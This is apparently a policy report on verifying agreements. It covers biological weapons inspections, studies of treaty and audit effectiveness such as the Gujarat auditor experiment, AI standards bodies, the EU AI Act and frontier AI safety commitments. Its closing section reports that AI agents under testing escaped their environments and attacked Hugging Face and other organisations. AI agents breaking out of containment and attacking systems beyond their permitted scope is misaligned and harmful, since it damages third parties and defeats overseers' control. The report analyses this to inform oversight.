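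The technical objection was reasonable. A weapons programme can use the same fermenters as a vaccine plant, and a few cells can grow into a large stock within days. Material accounting is of little use for something that multiplies, and AI models pose the same difficulty because they are easily copied. But the draft's supporters wanted declarations and visits that would make a large programme harder to hide, and never claimed that the draft could track every culture. Trial visits in Britain and elsewhere had also suggested that managed access could protect secrets at biological sites too.

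Some of the trials failed to build confidence. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. Russian officials toured sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer in 1994, and the visits left American companies worried about their secrets. The visits stopped within a few years without settling Western doubts about Russia's military laboratories. Unlike the chemical industry, the American drug industry later lobbied against strong inspections. A badly run pilot can turn the people who have to host inspectors against inspections.

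In the autumn of 2001, a few weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people there. The Bush administration responded with more biodefence research, tighter domestic controls on pathogens and calls for other countries to pass criminal laws, but it did not reconsider the protocol. Officials who already thought inspection ineffective could read the attack as a reason to invest in defence, whereas Iraq's secret nuclear programme had revealed a specific gap in safeguards that the major powers wanted to close. In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to set up a working group to discuss verification again, half a century after they had left it out of the treaty.

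## Statistical studies and field experiments on audits and treaties

The history of a single regime cannot show what states or companies would have done without it. Researchers try to estimate this by comparing those a rule covers with those it does not. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the two groups are otherwise, and in most of these studies the members chose to join, so they may already have differed from non-members. Researchers have avoided this problem by using a lottery to test ways of hiring auditors, but nobody can assign treaties to countries at random.

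### Which treaties have measurable effects

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched more than 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not.

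*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, compares four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed able to make treaties more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. This finding supports Downs against the managerial school, which relied heavily on transparency.

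This does not show that inspections are useless. A committee that reads governments' own reports and an agency that puts cameras in a nuclear plant could both count as oversight, and we can learn little about the stronger arrangements from an average across such different ones. The finding on enforcement may also partly reflect which states are willing to accept penalties, as may Downs's data. Hoffman and colleagues also infer that successful treaties work by changing norms and expectations rather than through slower legal processes, which is closer to what defenders of soft law believe.

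The pooled studies cover a tiny share of the world's treaties, which number at least 250,000, and their poor average result doesn't rule out a few large successes, such as the Montreal Protocol. Security treaties are especially hard to judge. Almost every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so there are few outsiders to compare members with, and most of those outsiders wanted nuclear weapons.

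### Voluntary codes with and without outside checks

Companies are easier to study because there are more of them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after several accidents, especially the one at Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code.

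King and Lenox used public data on toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and compared that with each plant's actual releases. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly.

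Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by less than 2. Without this comparison, the code would have looked like a success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period studied.

The finding that members improved more slowly than non-members is less certain than the finding that membership brought no benefit. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. Or the code may have drawn campaigners' attention to companies outside it, in which case it did some good that a comparison of members with non-members would not show.

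Potoski and Prakash found better results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes management systems and sets no pollution limits, but an outside auditor must certify that a company meets the standard. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) compared about 3,700 American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified plants complied better with the law. A companion article that year found that they also reduced emissions more. Both articles used statistical models to adjust for the kinds of plants that seek certification, but these cannot fully account for a manager's commitment to the environment.

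Outside certification is the most obvious explanation for the difference, and later events in the chemical industry are consistent with it. When Lenox presented the results again in 2002, an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful voluntary programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

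Companies also had different reasons to join the two codes. The chemical association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so a company that joined for the lobbying had to adopt the code too. A plant had to seek ISO 14001 for its own sake and pay for the audit, which probably put off managers who did not intend to change anything. Government inspectors already visited the plants that Potoski and Prakash studied, so an auditor's visit could help a manager find a violation before an inspector did. In the nuclear power industry, which King and Lenox use as a contrast, the companies' own institute twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which shut down a plant in one case.

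### Pressure from lists and audits

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse studied how quickly countries made financing terrorism a crime after FATF's current public lists began in 2010. Listed countries changed their laws sooner than unlisted countries, and she attributes much of this to pressure from banks and investors. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on FATF's milder list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

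FATF does not choose countries at random, though, and a country with weak financial laws may be losing investors for other reasons. Morse also measures whether a country passes a law, which a government can do without prosecuting anyone. Her work is good evidence that a body with no legal powers can change legislation in countries that need foreign capital, but weaker evidence that it reduces the crime those laws target.

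The effect of ICAO's audits is hard to measure for other reasons. Countries with high audit scores tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better airports, so they would probably have fewer accidents even without audits. Accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a country has improved. A country with 100,000 flights a year and two accidents per million flights would average one accident every five years. It has a 37 per cent chance of going five years without one by luck alone, and if audits halved the risk, that chance would rise only to 61 per cent. Serious AI accidents may be rarer still, so an AI inspectorate would have to judge itself by something it can measure more often, such as how closely its auditors' findings match those of an independent repeat of the same test.

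### A lottery for auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used that measure in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

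The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant would cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

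The experiment covered all 473 plants, most of them textile factories, that had to submit these audits in two regions. A lottery moved 233 plants to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a flat $900 from a central fund. This was enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700, which kept the average fee the same.

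Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare the two groups. For particulates, a common form of air pollution, auditors under the old system reported only 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the repeat readings showed 59 per cent above it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

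| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system thus removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, though the first row shows that some auditors still skewed their results. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. These firms already knew how to measure pollution correctly, and did so more often when a favourable report no longer helped them win business.

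The researchers also measured pollution at both groups about six months after the last audits, and it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. For one standard measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharge without further treatment, where the legal limit is 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

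The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Plants seem to have cleaned up only enough to avoid severe penalties. Honest audits changed their conduct because the regulator was prepared to act on the results, as the inspection model in the theory section would predict.

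The estimate of the fall in pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. Part of the fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the estimate drops to about 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They put the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but call these figures tentative. In the longer run, plants might find ways to bribe the people who do the repeat checks.

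The experiment made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors did report noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat, so the bonus probably helped. The changes also depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and go on inventing numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, even with some repeat checks.

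### Who should choose and pay the inspectors

Companies should pay for their own inspections, but they should not choose the inspector or negotiate the fee. An AI body could collect a fixed charge from developers, keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them itself. It would also need a second team to repeat some of the evaluations. Repeating even a modest share is enough to worry an evaluator who cheats regularly. If an evaluator files false results from ten visits and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one gets checked is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10).

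The same principle applies when inspectors monitor states. A government that can reject individual inspectors, as it can under nuclear safeguards, has some of the power the Gujarat plants had over their auditors, especially if it rejects the strict ones. A state that provides much of an inspectorate's budget can also threaten to withhold the money. Limiting rejections and fixing contributions would weaken both kinds of pressure, although a powerful state could still refuse to pay.

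Some of the Gujarat design would be hard to copy for AI. A laboratory can measure pollution in a water sample with a standard method, but two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, because a more skilful team can draw out more of what the model can do. A bonus for matching a second team's result could then reward auditors for guessing that result. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer surely would.

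None of this requires a treaty, so a voluntary scheme could adopt it from the start. But the plants in Gujarat could not legally refuse an audit, and about 30 per cent of them still failed to submit a report in a given year. Developers in a voluntary scheme could leave if assigned a strict auditor. Independent auditors therefore make a voluntary scheme more informative, but they also make members more likely to leave unless governments or large customers insist on membership.

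### Who joins, and what nobody records

The studies of treaties suffer most from self-selection. A treaty will look effective even if it has changed nothing when the only states that join are those that already meant to comply. If the worst offenders join to deflect criticism, as the dirtier chemical companies did, it will look useless or harmful even if it helps a little. In the review by Hoffman and colleagues, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful estimated effects, according to YFile, York University's news site. The researchers suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward. If so, the convention may have attracted bad governments rather than made them worse.

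Statistical corrections help, but they do not always settle whether a rule changes behaviour. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference came from the kind of states that accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched similar states and still found an effect. The dispute concerned a published rule and openly recorded behaviour, in one of the fields where treaties seem to work best.

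A new AI body could produce better evidence about its own work by choosing at random which developers to inspect first, which reports to check again, or which regulators to assess under a new method. Such trials would show which procedures find more errors, but they could not show whether the agreement restrains a government that badly wants to break it.

None of these studies measured anything like a secret race for a strategic technology. A textile plant that cheated saved the cost of treating its waste, and the regulator could cut off its electricity. A government that hid a large AI training run might expect a lasting military advantage and would have no regulator above it. Its cheating might also never appear in the data, as when the Soviet Union left its biological weapons programme out of its declarations.

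## AI technical standards and the laws that rely on them

Countries, including the United States and China, already write AI standards together. Since 2017 they have done much of this work in SC 42, a committee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its standards are voluntary, so they matter mostly where a law, customer, insurer or court relies on them.

### How SC 42 writes a standard

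In SC 42, each country's national standards organisation casts one vote. Companies, universities and campaign groups have no vote. They send experts to a national committee, which settles the country's position, and some of those experts also help draft the text. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating countries and 25 observers.

A standard usually begins as a proposal from one country. If enough participating countries vote for it and at least five offer experts, a working group writes a draft. The committee circulates drafts for comment until it reaches consensus, which by ISO's definition means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all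 votes are against. If the drafters make technical changes after that, the countries vote again, over eight weeks.

If all 45 participating countries and no others voted, 12 objections would defeat a draft. Abstentions do not count, so if 15 of the 45 abstained, eight objections would be enough. In interviews, experts told Roberts and Ziosi that members from poorer countries often abstain because they have few people following the work. This gives the votes of the other countries more weight.

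ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to write. On the slowest timetable, a standard that a country proposed in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would have come out in November 2025. ISO also has faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. But the committee then examines the text less closely, and a company may find it easier to get its own methods adopted.

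According to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), SC 42 has published dozens of documents, mostly on vocabulary and management. It has done less work on how to test a model.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best known of these documents is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess risks and effects on the public, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier examines the organisation's paperwork, then visits to check whether staff follow it. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

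None of this sets a pass mark for a model. Suppose two developers test whether their models can break into computer networks. One refuses to release a model that succeeds in more than 1 per cent of attempts, and the other accepts up to 20 per cent. Both could hold the certificate if each had assessed the risk, recorded its reasons and followed its own procedure. The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a customer has to read the certificate's scope.

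A certificate for behaviour would have to name a version of a model, a test and a result. Buyers would learn more from it than from a certificate for the organisation, but some experts told Roberts and Ziosi that language models change so often that it might lose its value soon after it was issued. They thought certifying the organisation might therefore be better. That is reasonable for a bank choosing a supplier, but it serves a government poorly when it wants to know whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

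A case under European product law shows the risk of relying on process checks alone. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010 through their own inspection.

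### Who checks the certifier

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American audit firm. An accreditation body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had confirmed that Schellman was competent to issue it. Accreditation bodies belong to a worldwide association (formerly the International Accreditation Forum), whose members assess one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A customer in Japan can therefore rely on a certificate from an American firm without investigating the firm.

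This system of mutual recognition already works across borders without a treaty, and a new AI body could use it instead of building its own. ISO and IEC have published a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify AI management systems. A similar arrangement covers laboratories that test products, and it could one day cover those that test AI models.

But each body in the chain mostly checks the competence and procedures of the one below it, and nobody routinely repeats the original audit. The company also chooses and pays its certifier, the same arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. Mutual recognition can spread a lenient certificate as easily as a strict one. Governments do not have to accept these certificates unless they have agreed to.

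### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard gains legal force most directly when a law refers to it. The legislature can require companies to follow the standard or, as the EU does, give some legal advantage to those that do. Regulators then don't have to write the technical detail themselves, but part of the law's content depends on an unelected committee.

Trade rules can also give international standards legal weight. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2002 Peru won a case against an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, because an international food standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Peruvian sardines".

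Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, treats this WTO agreement as one of the main ways to spread AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi give more weight to its exceptions, which in practice let countries depart from international standards. Their view is probably more accurate for frontier AI. The agreement covers goods, so it applies to AI in a car or a medical scanner, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet is probably selling a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are much weaker. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. The agreement can also work against safety, since a country whose rules are stricter than a lax international standard may have to justify the difference.

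Governments can also promote standards through their own purchasing. Since 2014 Britain has required suppliers to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate for certain government contracts, and a ministry that buys AI could similarly require certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Large private customers can sometimes impose such requirements too. But Roberts and Ziosi doubt that any one group of buyers can push AI developers as hard as a supermarket chain pushes its suppliers, because many different industries buy the same general-purpose models.

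In 1894 American fire insurers began to pay for tests of electrical equipment, and the laboratory they supported became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on appliances. They could do this because fires were common enough for them to learn which equipment was dangerous. Insurers have no similar history of AI catastrophes to learn from, so they can't easily tell which AI standard justifies a lower premium.

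Courts may use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo point out that following one can help a defendant in an American negligence case but is not conclusive. In 1932 an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked radio receivers that would have warned of it, although few tugs carried them at the time. Following a weak AI standard would therefore not reliably protect a company, but a company becomes liable only after someone has suffered harm and can prove the cause.

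### The EU's late standards

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to build law on AI standards. It places most of its detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and separate duties on general-purpose models. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, covering matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. The Commission then asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these into harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way.

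A standard can also reduce outside checking. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers assess their own systems. A provider of biometric identification can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an independent body must assess the system.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, described in the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The measures save time by reducing the number of people who can object. CEN and CENELEC can publish a draft without a further formal vote if the public enquiry vote is favourable, and small groups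 of experts who are already active can finish the texts.

The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline. It covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17, the Act's article on that subject. Providers can now show that they have the right procedures, but they still have no harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness. The EU wrote this standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, partly because ISO's approach to risk centres on the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

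Legislators had meanwhile postponed the duties, giving the missing standards as one of their reasons. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Tying a law's start date to its standards gives anyone who dislikes the law a reason to delay them, though nobody has shown that companies stalled the committees on purpose. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission has since proposed clearer deadlines and rules for using that power, as part of a plan to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

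Duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission still had not requested standards for them. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as comparable to standards. Developers can use the code to show how they comply, but European Parliament researchers note that only a harmonised standard would give them the presumption of conformity.

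Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and seek access to the model's source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers come close to compulsory inspection of frontier developers. They depend on control of access to a large market, as the American checks on foreign aviation regulators did, so they have little effect on a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratories abroad. The Act also excludes military uses.

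The EU's experience suggests that laws do not always have to wait for standards. For general-purpose models, legislators imposed duties and created an enforcer before any harmonised standard existed, and a code of practice filled part of the gap. For high-risk systems, they waited for the standards, which delayed the rules by more than a year. It is too early to tell whether the faster route works better, because a regulator that has to judge whether testing is "adequate" without an agreed method may lose in court.

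### Audit laws in American states

Illinois will require AI audits starting in 2028, and California has opted for a registry of AI auditors. An audit law needs a standard for the auditors to apply. Without one, they would probably check whether a developer follows its own safety policy, and a developer with a vague policy would pass easily.

A registry helps customers find an auditor, but it serves as accreditation only if someone tests auditors before listing them and can remove those who do poor work. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord of September 2026 raise the same problem. Developers can also choose the most lenient auditor on a registry unless someone else assigns the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

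### The case for relying on standards bodies

Cihon made an early and influential case for using existing standards bodies to govern AI. These bodies could spread safe practices, give rival laboratories some evidence about each other's conduct and help governments build trust before attempting stricter agreements. If states later created a specialised AI agency, it could adopt the existing standards, much as the main treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO standards.

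Like Downs, Cihon distinguished standards that companies adopt willingly, such as Wi-Fi, from those that need rewards or enforcement, such as pollution limits. Rewards can work on a large scale. In 2017, more than 360,000 certificates for the environmental standard ISO 14001 were in force across 171 countries, although certification could cost over $100,000 for a single site. But Cihon expected incentives to weaken as the activity moved further from the customer, and thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to emerge without deliberate effort. Training a frontier model is also far from the customer, since no customer sees it.

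Mueller and Yoo prefer private standards to traditional regulation as the main way to govern AI. They admit that standards are imperfect but argue that they should be compared with real governments, which are slow and short of expertise. The EU had spent more than a year on a draft built around single-purpose systems when the success of ChatGPT forced legislators to rework it. The EU also presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations or more poses systemic risk, but the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later reportedly matched leading systems with much less training compute. With private standards, companies could try several approaches at once and keep the best.

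Mueller and Yoo's argument that standards bodies move faster than governments is weaker than it looks. The committees writing the EU's standards took years even though they didn't need a parliament's approval, and Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies recreate many of the delays of government in order to be fair. They also describe how ISO, with the support of many governments, planned a complete set of standards for computer networks in advance in the 1980s. Those standards lost to the simpler protocols of today's internet, whose engineers approved a design only after seeing it work. An AI body that hurried to standardise untested evaluations could make the same mistake as ISO.

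Compliance is also not guaranteed. To secure it, Mueller and Yoo rely on the threat of regulation and on public anger at companies that choose weak standards. The chemical industry faced both after the Bhopal disaster, yet King and Lenox found no benefit from its code. ISO 14001 did better, but at plants that government inspectors already visited. Standards seem to work best alongside a regulator, an arrangement closer to the European model than to Mueller and Yoo's proposal.

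### Who writes the rules, and what they can measure

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards. They asked about one case, unfair bias in language models. The interviewees respected the established bodies for their procedures and broad membership, but most international AI standards had few users, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for their varied views, so the study is better at identifying problems than at showing how common they are.

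Several interviewees worried about the influence of large technology companies. A company with offices in many countries can place experts on several national committees and so influence more than one vote. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Mueller and Yoo reply that rich companies also dominate lobbying over laws, and that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers often want different things. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, so that if civil society groups made up 15 per cent of a committee, the other 85 per cent could not declare a consensus over their objections.

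The public in Europe cannot easily judge how serious the problem is. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported an official inquiry prompted by a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence. According to documents from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the group alleges that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and objects that the European committee's membership and minutes are not public. The European Commission (2025) had replied that it was not responsible for what the private bodies write or how, and could only accept or reject the result. In November 2026 the ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Euronews (2024)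 reported a ruling by the EU's highest court that an overriding public interest justified disclosing finished harmonised standards, which their publishers had treated as copyrighted products.

Some leading AI developers hardly take part in standards committees. Cihon noticed their absence in 2019, and interviewees later said the same of OpenAI. These companies do not need common standards to make their products work, and many prefer newer groups that move faster. Committees with many technology companies can therefore lack the people who know most about frontier models.

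That knowledge matters because the science of measuring AI is immature. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. A laboratory that tries ten times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one that tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance. Two honest, accredited laboratories could therefore report opposite results. A standard could fix the number of attempts, but a better prompt might raise the success rate from 2 per cent to 30 per cent, and a standards committee cannot specify prompts that nobody has found yet.

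Roberts and Ziosi would therefore divide the work. ISO and similar bodies would standardise settled matters, such as how to manage risk and record tests, while industry groups and the government institutes that evaluate AI models would write detailed test specifications and revise them often. This seems the most practical arrangement, and an international body could start on it without a treaty. Someone would still need to connect the two levels, since the standards committees and the government institutes appear to have weak links.

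It might also leave poorer countries with even less influence, since few of them have such institutes. They already send smaller delegations, and one interviewee thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Attempts to include more people have slowed the work when new members reopened questions that others had nearly settled. Steady grants would help more than occasional invitations, because they would let the same experts keep attending. Without such grants, a country could have a formal vote on AI standards but no staff to use it, and still have to follow those standards because trade rules or foreign customers require it.

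## What companies and governments have agreed on frontier AI, and what they have refused

Standards committees have set few limits on frontier models, but companies and governments have made promises about them since 2023. The companies have mostly promised to test their models, publish safety policies and let outsiders examine their work. Governments have signed one binding treaty, which barely covers frontier development, and many non-binding statements. The record is only three years long. In that time, companies have kept some promises and rewritten others, and during one summer AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

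### The Seoul pledge

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the dangers they discussed. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to TVC News. Four more companies joined later.

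Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could raise one and still keep its word, and nobody had the job of checking compliance.

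METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies in March 2025, a month after the pledge's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit (Google DeepMind by only four days), so the pledge can have prompted at most nine. Several of those nine came out in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI, Elon Musk's company, published only a draft and did not produce a final version within the three months it had promised.

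The pledge was also too vague to settle disputes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a report on its safety tests. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public promises. Nobody had the authority to interpret the text, so there was no way to decide who was right.

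SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve published policies against 65 criteria, many of them from risk management in older industries, and gave scores between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best part of every policy would have earned only about half the available marks. Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored sixteen companies on promises made earlier, in 2023. The average score was about half, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

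Both sets of grades are based on public documents, so a company that guards its models well but keeps the details secret could score zero on security, and one that writes well about tests it rarely runs could score highly. The low marks therefore show that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep many of their promises, not that companies have broken them.

The Seoul pledge did lead to a law in California. In September 2025, sixteen months after the pledge, the state required large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators noted in the bill that leading companies already published such policies voluntarily, but unevenly. This fits the argument that voluntary rules can prepare the way for binding ones, since companies that already had a policy lost little when the state made it mandatory.

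California's legislators also kept the pledge's main weakness, which is that each developer decides what its own policy contains. A developer can change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

The G7 concentrated on reporting. It issued a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a questionnaire on how companies apply it. About twenty organisations answered in the first round. Because they all answered the same questions, their responses are easier to compare than a dozen separate safety policies. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can reply in general terms or decline to take part. Companies therefore give up very little by participating, as with Downs's coordination rules.

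### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises of any large developer in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It committed to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The company removed that commitment in a new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

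Anthropic understood its pledge and had the means to keep it, so the managerial explanations for broken promises do not fit this case. Keeping the pledge had become a greater competitive disadvantage because rivals had made no equivalent promise. Downs and his colleagues would have expected a deep commitment without enforcement to fail in about this way.

The company reasonably argued for the change on the grounds that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the world may be no safer and the least careful developer may end up in front. OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its policy in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But when each company's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint, a single careless company can free all the others from their promises. An agreement among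 them would need verification so that each could see what the rest are doing.

Anthropic at least changed its policy publicly, so critics could compare the old and new versions. A company bound by a contract might have had more reason to hide a similar change.

### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that OpenAI had also acknowledged that its agents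 hacked websites, including an Australian government data portal.

In their earlier promises, governments and companies had concentrated on testing models before release, but the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches happened during tests. A rule requiring more tests of dangerous capabilities could therefore increase risk unless it also covered how companies contain models during testing.

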